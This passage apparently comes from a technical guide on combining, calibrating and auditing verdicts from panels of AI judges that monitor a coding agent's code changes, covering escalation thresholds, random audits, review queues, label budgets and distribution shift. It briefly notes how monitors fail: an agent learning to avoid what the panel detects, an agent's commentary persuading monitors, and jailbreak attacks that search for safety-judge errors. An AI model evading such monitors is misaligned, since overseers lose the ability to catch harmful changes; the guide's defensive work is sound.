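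Escalation is one of several ways to handle a conflict. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, apply belief functions to the documents that a question-answering system retrieves. They move some of the conflict mass to "unknown", or all of it under Yager's rule. Depending on how much mass is moved, the system answers, explains that its sources disagree, or declines. They estimate that on ambiguous questions the system made up information in 34.8% of cases, compared with 45.3% for an existing method, though declining more questions may explain part of the difference. For a panel, explaining the disagreement makes sense when a person will act on the verdict, but a program that has to run or block a command can't use an explanation.

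### Thresholds with a guarantee

Developers who don't trust an overseer's confidence can measure how accurate its verdicts are above each level of confidence. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, turn this into a guarantee for judges that choose the better of two answers:

1. Prompt a cheap judge five times, each time with five examples of the preferences of a different human annotator. Average the probabilities it gives to each answer. The higher average determines the verdict and serves as the confidence.
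2. Take about 500 pairs with human preferences. Starting with a very strict confidence threshold, count how many verdicts pass it and how many of those differ from the human majority.
3. Calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given those counts.
4. Lower the threshold step by step for as long as this upper limit stays within the permitted error rate.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with a stronger judge, using only the pairs that the cheaper judge left unsettled.

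Each pair goes to the cheapest judge first, then to more expensive ones until one is confident enough. If none is, the system gives no verdict, and the developer can send the pair to a person.

Step 3 separates the method from simply reading off the observed error rate. Suppose 100 verdicts pass a single judge's threshold and 5 are wrong. If we accept a 10% risk of being mistaken, the upper limit on the true error rate is 9.1%, so the threshold is acceptable if the permitted rate is 10%. With 6 wrong, the limit is 10.3% and the threshold fails.

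For a cascade of three judges, Jung and colleagues divide the 10% risk equally among them. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that the calibration set yields thresholds that meet the target. Jung and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 1,000 random divisions of each dataset into calibration and test items:

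| Dataset | Target agreement with people | Coverage | Settled verdicts that came from GPT-4 | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 90% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 17.5% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 28.9% | 90.2% |

When GPT-4 alone settled every pair, it agreed with people on about 78% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and 63% of the Auto-J pairs. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate, without the safety margin, met the target in only about half of the runs on the first two datasets. To provide the guarantee, the cascade left between 37% and 57% of pairs unsettled.

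The simulated annotators in step 1 improved calibration, though perhaps not by imitating people. On one set of chat questions, they reduced the gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095. Replacing the annotators' preferences with random labels still reduced it to 0.113, so most of the gain probably came from varying the examples and averaging. Repeating the prompts is also expensive. Compared with asking GPT-4 once about every pair on Chatbot Arena, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much with five prompts per judge and 0.66 times as much with one. Using one prompt reduced coverage only slightly, to 60.9% of pairs.

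Newer systems also use a judge's confidence to decide when to escalate. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a judge that returns a decision and its probabilities but no explanation, with GPT-6 as the stronger judge. When the first judge's confidence was at least 0.9, the two were about equally accurate (94.7% and 94.4%), so escalating those items would not have improved accuracy. Confidence was a weaker sign of errors on pairs that used style to mislead the judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tries a second kind of evaluation on uncertain items before abstaining, which lets it decide more items within the same error limit.

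### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee assumes that new items resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others. At the 85% target, coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%, but 91.0% of runs still met the target. The change in inputs was mild, because both sets of answers came from the same website. According to *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), such guarantees can fail on a different dataset unless someone rechecks them. Its method sets a threshold for each known type of input and uses a cautious one for anything unfamiliar. A new version of a coding agent could well count as unfamiliar.

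The target, agreement with the majority of people, is also limited because the majority can be wrong and may be slim. In one of Jung's examples, the cascade accepted a verdict that matched the human preference, although only 60% of the annotators shared it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that merging people's ratings into a single label often makes LLM judges appear to match or surpass humans when the raters disagree with each other.

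For monitors, a single limit on all errors can be useless. If 10% of changes are harmful, an overseer that labels every change harmless is right 90% of the time. It would meet a 90% accuracy target with full coverage and catch no harmful changes. The developer should set one limit for changes that the panel passes and another for those it blocks. With the costs in the running example and a perfect reviewer, the limits are 3% harmful among passed changes and 30% harmless among blocked ones.

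### Auditing verdicts that nobody disputes

If reviewers see only disputed changes, the developer never learns how often the panel is wrong when it agrees. Sending reviewers a random sample of undisputed changes as well fixes this.

The sample size depends on the rate of harmful changes the developer will tolerate. If 3% of the changes that a panel unanimously passes were harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n would be 0.97ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches 99. So if 99 audited changes include no harmful ones, the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3%. If one is harmful, the developer needs a sample of 157, with no others harmful, to draw the same conclusion.

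Audits usually cost more than the damage they directly prevent. Suppose a panel unanimously passes 9,000 changes a month and 1% of them are harmful. Reviewing them all would cost 27,000 and prevent 9,000 in damage. Auditing 100 would cost 300 and prevent about 100 in damage, so the other 200 pays for information about whether the harmful share has changed. If an update to one of the underlying models raised that share to 5%, the monthly damage would rise to 45,000, and an audit of 100 changes would almost certainly find at least one harmful change. Reviewing everything would then cost less than letting the damage continue.

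The developer also needs to audit a sample of unanimously blocked changes, because otherwise nobody would find out which ones were harmless. The developer can sample some groups more heavily, such as changes to payment code, as long as it corrects for this when calculating the overall error rate. Audit results also provide labels for recalibrating the overseers. Labels from disputed changes alone would make every overseer look less accurate than it is.

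### Asking another overseer first

The next reviewer can be another AI judge instead of a person. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) use a small labelled set to decide which judges to call on which items. They start with an empty panel and repeatedly add the judge that most reduces the squared error of the panel's predictions on held-out items. They stop when no remaining judge would reduce the error by more than a set amount. They then repeat the search within each group of items, which may add a specialist judge for that group alone.

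A judge's value depends on how much it adds to the current panel. A second prompt for a model already on the panel may add nothing, while a judge that is weak overall may be valuable for one kind of item. To send that judge the right items, the developer has to recognize them before calling it. The developer can route items by a test result or a disagreement between earlier judges, but not by whether an item is actually harmful, because that isn't known yet.

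The routed panel was right 73.3% of the time on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs that includes deliberately misleading ones, and called an average of 3.5 judges per item. A flat panel of all seven judges was right 66.9% of the time, and the best single judge 68.2%. For general chat preferences and for summaries, the routed panel stopped after one judge. When Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of one judge, the routed panel ignored them, but a method that weights judges by their estimated reliability got worse, with its squared error on LLMBar rising from 0.206 to 0.286.

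These results mainly show that routing can save money. Calling every judge and learning how to weight the verdicts gave a lower squared error than the routed panel in nine of ten tests, and the two were nearly equal in the tenth. The choice of specialists was also unstable, with the ones that Zhu and colleagues highlight appearing in only five or six of ten random splits of the data. On LLMBar, the method also used labels showing which pairs were adversarial, and real traffic doesn't come with such labels.

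Whether a more expensive judge is worth calling also depends on the kind of item. *Reasoning Is Not Free* reports that reasoning at length made judges substantially more accurate on mathematics and code, but helped little or did harm on simpler evaluations. A dispute about whether a change deletes data is therefore a better candidate for a reasoning judge than one about whether a reply is polite.

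### Ordering the queue when reviewers are scarce

Reviewers often can't check every item that deserves it, so the developer should rank items by how much expected loss a review would prevent rather than by disagreement. A perfect review prevents the expected loss from the better of the other two actions. That loss is 3.7 for the change that split the panel in the running example, which has a 0.633 probability of harm, but 5 for a change with a probability of 0.05 and 8 for one with a probability of 0.2. Reviewers should therefore check a change that all three overseers consider 95% likely to be safe before the one that split the panel.

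A shortage of reviewers has the same effect as a higher price per review. If there is only enough time for reviews that save at least 6, review is worthwhile between 0.06 and 0.40, and the developer should block the change in the running example. Ranking by raw scores would be a mistake because some monitors are systematically more severe than others, as Apollo Research found.

Brunello and colleagues tested how much a reviewer's work can be reduced by checking entries in a good order. Their two reviewers had found that 42.5% of 275 entries in FOLIO, a dataset that pairs English text with logical formulas, contained a wrong formula, as did 42% of 100 entries in a second dataset, MALLS. The team then had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, judge each formula as right, wrong or uncertain, and propose a correction for any it judged wrong or uncertain. In a simulation, a reviewer checked the uncertain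 entries first, then those Gemma had called wrong, and finally those it had called right.

| Share of entries to review before 90% are correct | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| Formulas rewritten by the model, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Model's verdicts and corrections, uncertain entries first | 20% | 5% |

The middle row shows that some of the saving comes from the model's own rewriting, especially on MALLS. Ordering entries by verdict works because the verdicts were informative. About half the entries got a "right" verdict, and over 97% of these were correct. A reviewer working down the list would reach the remaining errors in that half last, which is another reason for random audits.

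The simulated reviewer never makes a mistake, although the real ones disagreed on 9.1% of the FOLIO formulas. In a dataset that was already correct, the models' corrections introduced errors into up to 5% of the formulas. Brunello and colleagues advise testing the judge on a small labelled sample before using the method on new data, to confirm that the judge rarely marks correct formulas as wrong. Their ordering also gives all errors equal weight, so it wouldn't suit a queue of code changes, where missing a harmful change is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

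### Actions that nobody can undo

The lower threshold depends on how much damage a harmful change would do. If a team can easily roll a change back, the loss from a mistake might be 15 instead of 100, and review is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is above 3/15 = 0.20. If the change deletes the only copy of a database, the loss might be 1,000, and review is worthwhile above 0.003. Showing that the changes a panel passes are harmful less often than that would take about 1,000 audits with no harmful change found. Few developers will have that many audits for a rare type of action, so it is simpler to require review of every irreversible action, whatever the panel reports.

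Blocking such actions becomes more attractive when the reviewer is fallible. If a mistake carries a loss of 1,000 and the reviewer errs 5% of the time, review is the best choice only when the probability of harm is between about 0.004 and 0.11. Above that range, the risk that the reviewer approves a disastrous change outweighs the loss from blocking a harmless one. The system should hold a change while it awaits review, because a delay is usually easier to repair than a deletion.

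### What the reviewer knows

A reviewer who sees "two of three overseers say harmful" may go along with the majority. The review then adds little evidence, even if the reviewer would have been accurate alone. Brunello's reviewers corrected the datasets without seeing the outputs of the models under test. A developer can similarly show the reviewer the change first, ask for a provisional verdict, and only then reveal the overseers' reasons. Audited items should look the same as disputed ones, so that the reviewer can't tell which changes the panel has already passed.

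Hiding everything from the reviewer would waste time, though. If A and B flag a change as deleting data and C doesn't, the reviewer should know that the disagreement is about data deletion. Quotations from the code supporting each side, like those Xu required from the models, can show the reviewer the evidence without revealing how the panel voted. Including the agent's own commentary is riskier, since it may persuade a person as easily as a monitor.

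The reviewer's average accuracy may also overstate their accuracy on escalated items, which are harder than most. Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each of a sample of Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the cascade settled, compared with 81.5% on pairs it left unsettled. A reviewer who errs on 5% of all changes might err on 20% of the escalated ones, and review would then be worthwhile only between 0.06 and 0.18. The cascade's calibration accounts for this by measuring each stronger judge only on the items that cheaper judges couldn't settle, and a developer can test human reviewers the same way.

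Audits are also less accurate if reviewers tend to miss what the panel misses, as happened with the testers and the monitor in Anthropic's study. If an auditor catches half of the harmful changes that the panel passes, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of about 2%. A reviewer that reads the same code as the panel and is built on a similar model is the most likely to repeat its mistakes. Running the disputed change in a test environment gives the reviewer evidence that none of the overseers had.

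## Testing the combined verdict before relying on it

The rules for combining verdicts give widely different answers for the split panel in the running example. Theory can eliminate some of them, but a developer needs labelled changes to find out which works best for a particular panel. Once the labels exist, comparing rules takes little extra work, because each overseer assesses each change only once and a program can then apply any number of rules to the saved verdicts.

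### A test on held-out items

1. Run the whole panel on a batch of recent items and save every verdict.
2. Separate the items on which the overseers agree from the disputed ones. Draw items at random from each group for people to label, taking a larger share of the disputed ones.
3. Split the labelled items into two parts. Use the first part to fit or choose everything that needs data, such as calibration curves, weights and cut-offs.
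4. Apply the finished rule to the second part. Do the same with a majority vote, the plain mean and the single overseer that did best on the first part.
5. Reweight the results so that each group counts according to its share of all items, and also report the two groups separately.

The best single overseer may outperform the combined verdict, as Kohli's best judge beat the panel on most datasets. Choosing that overseer on data separate from the test items keeps the comparison fair, because the highest score on any set of items is partly luck. If the labels span several months, the developer should fit the combining rule on the older items and test it on the newest, since in use the rule will be applied to items newer than those it was fitted on.

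Reweighting a labeled sample to match the full batch can greatly change the estimated error rate. Suppose a panel assesses 10,000 changes and disagrees on 1,000 of them. People label 300 agreed changes and 300 disputed ones, and find that the combining rule is wrong on 3 of the agreed changes and 60 of the disputed ones. The raw error rate is 63 out of 600, or 10.5%. Scaled to the full batch, those errors represent about 90 among the agreed changes and 200 among the disputed ones, so the estimated overall rate is about 2.9%.

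Each labelled item gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) builds on this method by also using an LLM's ratings of the unlabelled items. The estimate remains valid even if the LLM predicts human ratings badly, because the developer set the chances of selection and so knows them exactly.

How heavily to oversample depends on the purpose. For estimating the overall error rate, the standard method is Neyman allocation, which samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts it to language models. In this example, about 31% of the labels should come from disputed changes under this rule, compared with 10% under plain random sampling. Splitting the labels equally gives a better estimate for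 the disputed changes but a worse one overall.

### A more accurate rule can cost more

Suppose 100 of 1,000 test changes are harmful. As before, allowing a harmful change incurs a loss of 100 and blocking a harmless one incurs a loss of 10, so without reviews it is best to block a change whenever its probability of harm is above 0.091. A pool gives 80 changes a probability of harm of 0.75, 120 changes 0.25 and 800 changes 0.0125. It is calibrated, so these groups contain 60, 30 and 10 harmful changes.

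| Rule | Harmful changes allowed | Harmless changes blocked | Accuracy | Brier score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0.100 | 10,000 |
| Majority vote | 40 | 10 | 95% | 0.050 | 4,100 |
| Pool, blocking above 0.091 | 10 | 110 | 88% | 0.047 | 2,100 |

The majority vote is the most accurate rule but costs almost twice as much as the pool. The pool is less accurate than allowing everything but costs about a fifth as much. Sending the 120 middling changes to a perfect reviewer would reduce the pool's cost to 1,560.

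The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, is nearly the same for the vote and the pool. (For a rule that returns only labels, it equals the error rate.) It is still worth reporting because it measures the probabilities behind the decisions and doesn't depend on the costs, which may change. Accuracy and cost measure only the decisions made at one cut-off.

### How many labels it takes to tell two rules apart

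Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for comparing two systems on the same items:

labels needed = 7.85 × variance / (difference in accuracy)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The variance is calculated by scoring each item +1 if only the first system is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. In Kotawala's example, the systems are right 65% and 60% of the time and their results correlate at 0.30. The variance is 0.327, so the comparison takes 1,028 labels. Testing the systems on separate items would take about 1,470 labels for each.

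Two rules applied to the same panel usually agree far more often than two separate systems do. Suppose they reach different decisions on 6% of changes, with the first rule right on 4% of all changes and the second right on the other 2%. The variance is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596, and the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0596 / 0.0004 = 1,170 changes. But people need to label only the 70 or so on which the rules differ, because the other labels can't affect the comparison. The developer can find those 70 by running both rules on the saved verdicts. The other changes need labels only if the developer wants to measure how accurate either rule is.

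Differences in cost can be harder to confirm than differences in accuracy, because a few missed harmful changes account for most of the cost. If the pool in the table blocks everything that the majority vote blocks, testing about 200 changes would be enough to confirm that the vote is more accurate, but confirming that the pool has a lower cost would take about 600.

These are minimum numbers. A developer who compares five rules with a baseline should accept only a 1% risk of a false alarm in each comparison, which raises the number required by about half. More items are also needed when they are similar, because each one adds less information. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, had too little data to reliably separate four of the nine pairs of models ranked next to each other in its top ten. Allowing for the similarity of questions within a subject raised that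 to six pairs. Changes from one coding session may be similar in the same way.

McNemar's test is the standard tool for results this close. It uses only the items on which exactly one system is right. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the "mid-p" version needs at most about three more pairs than the usual version, while the exact conditional version needs considerably more.

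### How far an AI judge can replace human labels

A stronger model could label the test items instead, with a smaller number of human labels to correct its bias. Suppose the model estimates that the panel is right on 93% of all items. If its estimate is 3 points higher than the human one on the items that people also labelled, the corrected estimate is 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that human labels are essential for this reason, and finds that combining them with a judge's verdicts gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone in some settings but not others.

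In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on how many human labels such methods can save. The result covers yes/no scores on randomly drawn items and any correction that is right on average. If ρ is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's scores, the developer needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as it would without the judge, however many verdicts the judge adds. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system under test, so such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

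The reduction in human labels is often smaller. Suppose the panel and the stronger model are each right on 90% of items. If their errors are independent, the model's verdicts reduce the number of human labels needed by up to 39%. If the model is also wrong on half of the items the panel gets wrong, the reduction falls to 20%. A model that makes many of the same errors as the panel is therefore a poor substitute for people in this test.

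Kim's calculations show the same limit. When ρ² is 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 LLM ratings are worth as much as 200 human ratings alone. Even with unlimited LLM ratings, matching those 200 would take at least 60 human ratings, or 100 if ρ² were 0.5.

A judge can save more labels if it makes fewer mistakes than the system under test, which can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If it makes half as many mistakes, it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of four. In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that yes/no verdicts could save more than half the labels only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

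### Choosing which items people label

Labels are most useful where the AI verdicts predict them poorly. In Kim's example, two groups of 500 items have ρ² values of 0.8 and 0.3. Matching 200 ordinary labels takes at least 94 labels, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. By the same formula, sampling both groups at one rate would take about 101, so the gain is small. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%.

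To estimate how closely a judge's scores correlate with human ratings, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, choose a whole set of items at once for people to rate. They draw 20 random sets of the required size and, for each set, calculate how well the judge agrees with several other models. People rate only the set on which that agreement is closest to its value over all the items.

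In tests with five judges and 15 datasets of human ratings, this method reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with labeling a random set, and needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. The advantage was largest with very few labels and had mostly disappeared by 50 labels. The method beat random choice in only 54% of individual trials. It also relies on other models to show which sets are unrepresentative, and Unell and colleagues found that it could do worse than random choice in cases where those models probably failed to do so.

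Developers can also pick the items about which a model is least confident. But if they label only those, every other item has no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for that. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a better method, which is to predict where the model will be wrong, sample items in proportion to the predicted error, and mix in 10% uniform sampling. The uniform sampling gives every item some chance of selection, so developers can still find mistakes the model made confidently.

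### When the human labellers disagree

So far the test has used human labels as the correct answers. But when reviewers disagree about something like the clarity of a comment, merging their labels into one can reward a combining rule for being certain when it shouldn't be.

Suppose three of five reviewers call a comment unclear. Scored against the majority label, a rule that outputs 1.0 has a squared error of 0, and one that outputs 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16. Scored against all five labels, the first rule has an average squared error of 0.40 and the second 0.24. The rule that reflects the reviewers' split therefore scores better when the individual labels are kept.

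Merging labels can also make judges look as good as people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* examined ratings of code summaries, commit messages (short notes describing a code change) and code readability. Earlier studies had compared each judge with the median human rating, then compared that result with how well individual people agreed with each other. This favours the judge, because taking the median removes much of the noise in human ratings.

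The study proposes a matched comparison, which measures each human rater's agreement with the median of the other raters and uses the result as the standard for the judge. It does this separately for items with high, partial and low human agreement. The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The effect is clearest in ratings of how well commit messages explain the reason for a change. On the half of the messages that people disagreed about most, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median human rating, while people had an alpha of only 0.40 with each other. When a person was instead compared with the median of the other raters, the alpha was 0.57, which was not statistically significantly different from GPT-4's. Over all the messages, people scored slightly higher than GPT-4, at 0.78 to 0.75.

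Even a matched comparison can mislead on disputed items, because choosing items on which certain people disagreed makes those people look unreliable. The study tested this by putting a human rater in the judge's place and choosing items on which the other raters disagreed. When rating whether a code summary covers the right content, this person appeared to beat the others by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead under the same conditions was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30, so it isn't evidence of superhuman judgment.

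For developers who need one number, the study proposes a score called Human-Ceiling Agreement. For each item, let H be the average distance between two human ratings, J the average distance between the judge's rating and the human ones, and R the distance that random ratings would have. The item's weight w is R − H, or 0 if that is negative. Then

score = Σ w(R − J) / Σ w(R − H)

A random scorer gets 0, and a judge as close to people as they are to each other gets 1. In the study's example, ratings run from 1 to 5, all equally common, and the judge gives the first two items a 4:

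| Human ratings | R | H | J | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1.73 | 2.67 | any | 0 |

The judge scores 2.67 / 4.44 = 0.60. The third item doesn't affect this score because people's ratings of it vary more than random ratings would, so the score can't show how a judge handles the most disputed items. The study recommends having people judge those items.

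This score also allows a fair test of combined judges. The study used GPT-5.4-mini to run two published methods that combine ratings from several agents. In judging how well a commit message describes a change, the model alone scored 0.61, and the two methods scored 0.76 and 0.48. In judging how well the message explains the reason for the change, the model alone scored 0.62, and the methods scored 0.53 and 0.05. A developer who tested only the first method on the first criterion would have concluded that combining agents helps.

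### When the items change

A rule can pass every test and then fail on new kinds of items. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with safety judges, which decide whether a model's response to a harmful request is itself harmful. Earlier validation studies had reported high agreement between such judges and people. The researchers used five attack methods to get four open-weight models to comply with 100 harmful requests, and people then labelled 6,642 of the responses.

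On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four published judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. Changing the cut-offs would not have helped much. For responses from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Accuracy also varied with the model being judged. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama's responses to unmodified requests and 58% of those from a Gemma model.

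Part of this fall comes from how the researchers chose the responses. To reduce labeling, they first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, and had people label only the responses it flagged. People considered 1,437 of these (22%) harmful. This method left out most clear refusals, which any judge would get right, so the judges would be more accurate on all responses to the attacks. The study also can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. A developer who labels only flagged changes similarly won't learn how many bad ones went unflagged.

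The result is still a serious concern, because some attacks search for these errors. One tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful, much as best-of-n sampling finds answers that a reward model overrates. In one comparison, this attack appeared the most successful, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

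The judges' average scores showed no clear correlation with the human ratings, and on some kinds of request the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges got wrong.

New models can cause a similar shift without any attack. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats a trained judge's reliability on later models' answers as a separate question to test. For a panel that checks a coding agent, each new version of the agent is a reason to label a fresh sample.

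### Signs that a rule has stopped working

Between full tests, a developer can watch for these signs:

| Sign | Possible causes | Needs new labels? |
|---|---|---|
| The share of disputed items changes | New kinds of items, or an updated overseer | No |
| One overseer's flag rate moves and the others' don't | An update to that overseer, or a loss of information it used to receive | No |
| Verdicts change on a fixed set of old items | An update to an underlying model | No |
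| Reviewers overturn more verdicts | A less accurate rule, harder escalated items, or different reviewers | Yes |
| Random audits find more errors among agreed items | A new blind spot that the overseers share | Yes |

A falling dispute rate can be as worrying as a rising one. If two overseers switch to the same underlying model, they will disagree less and provide less independent evidence. An agent that has learned to avoid whatever the panel detects will also cause fewer disputes.

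Some variation is due to chance. If a panel normally disputes 10% of 1,000 changes a week, the standard deviation of the weekly figure is about 1 percentage point, so a rise to 11% could easily be chance, but a rise to 13% deserves attention. Changes in the rate of overturned verdicts take longer to detect because the numbers are smaller. If reviewers normally overturn 20% of 50 verdicts a week, the standard deviation is 5.7 points, and a single week at 30% could be chance. Four such weeks in a row would be strong evidence of a change.

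When a warning sign persists, the developer should send more items to review while people label a new sample. Refitting the weights may be enough if one overseer has become stricter. If the audits show that all the overseers now miss the same kind of change, new weights won't help, and the panel needs a different source of evidence.
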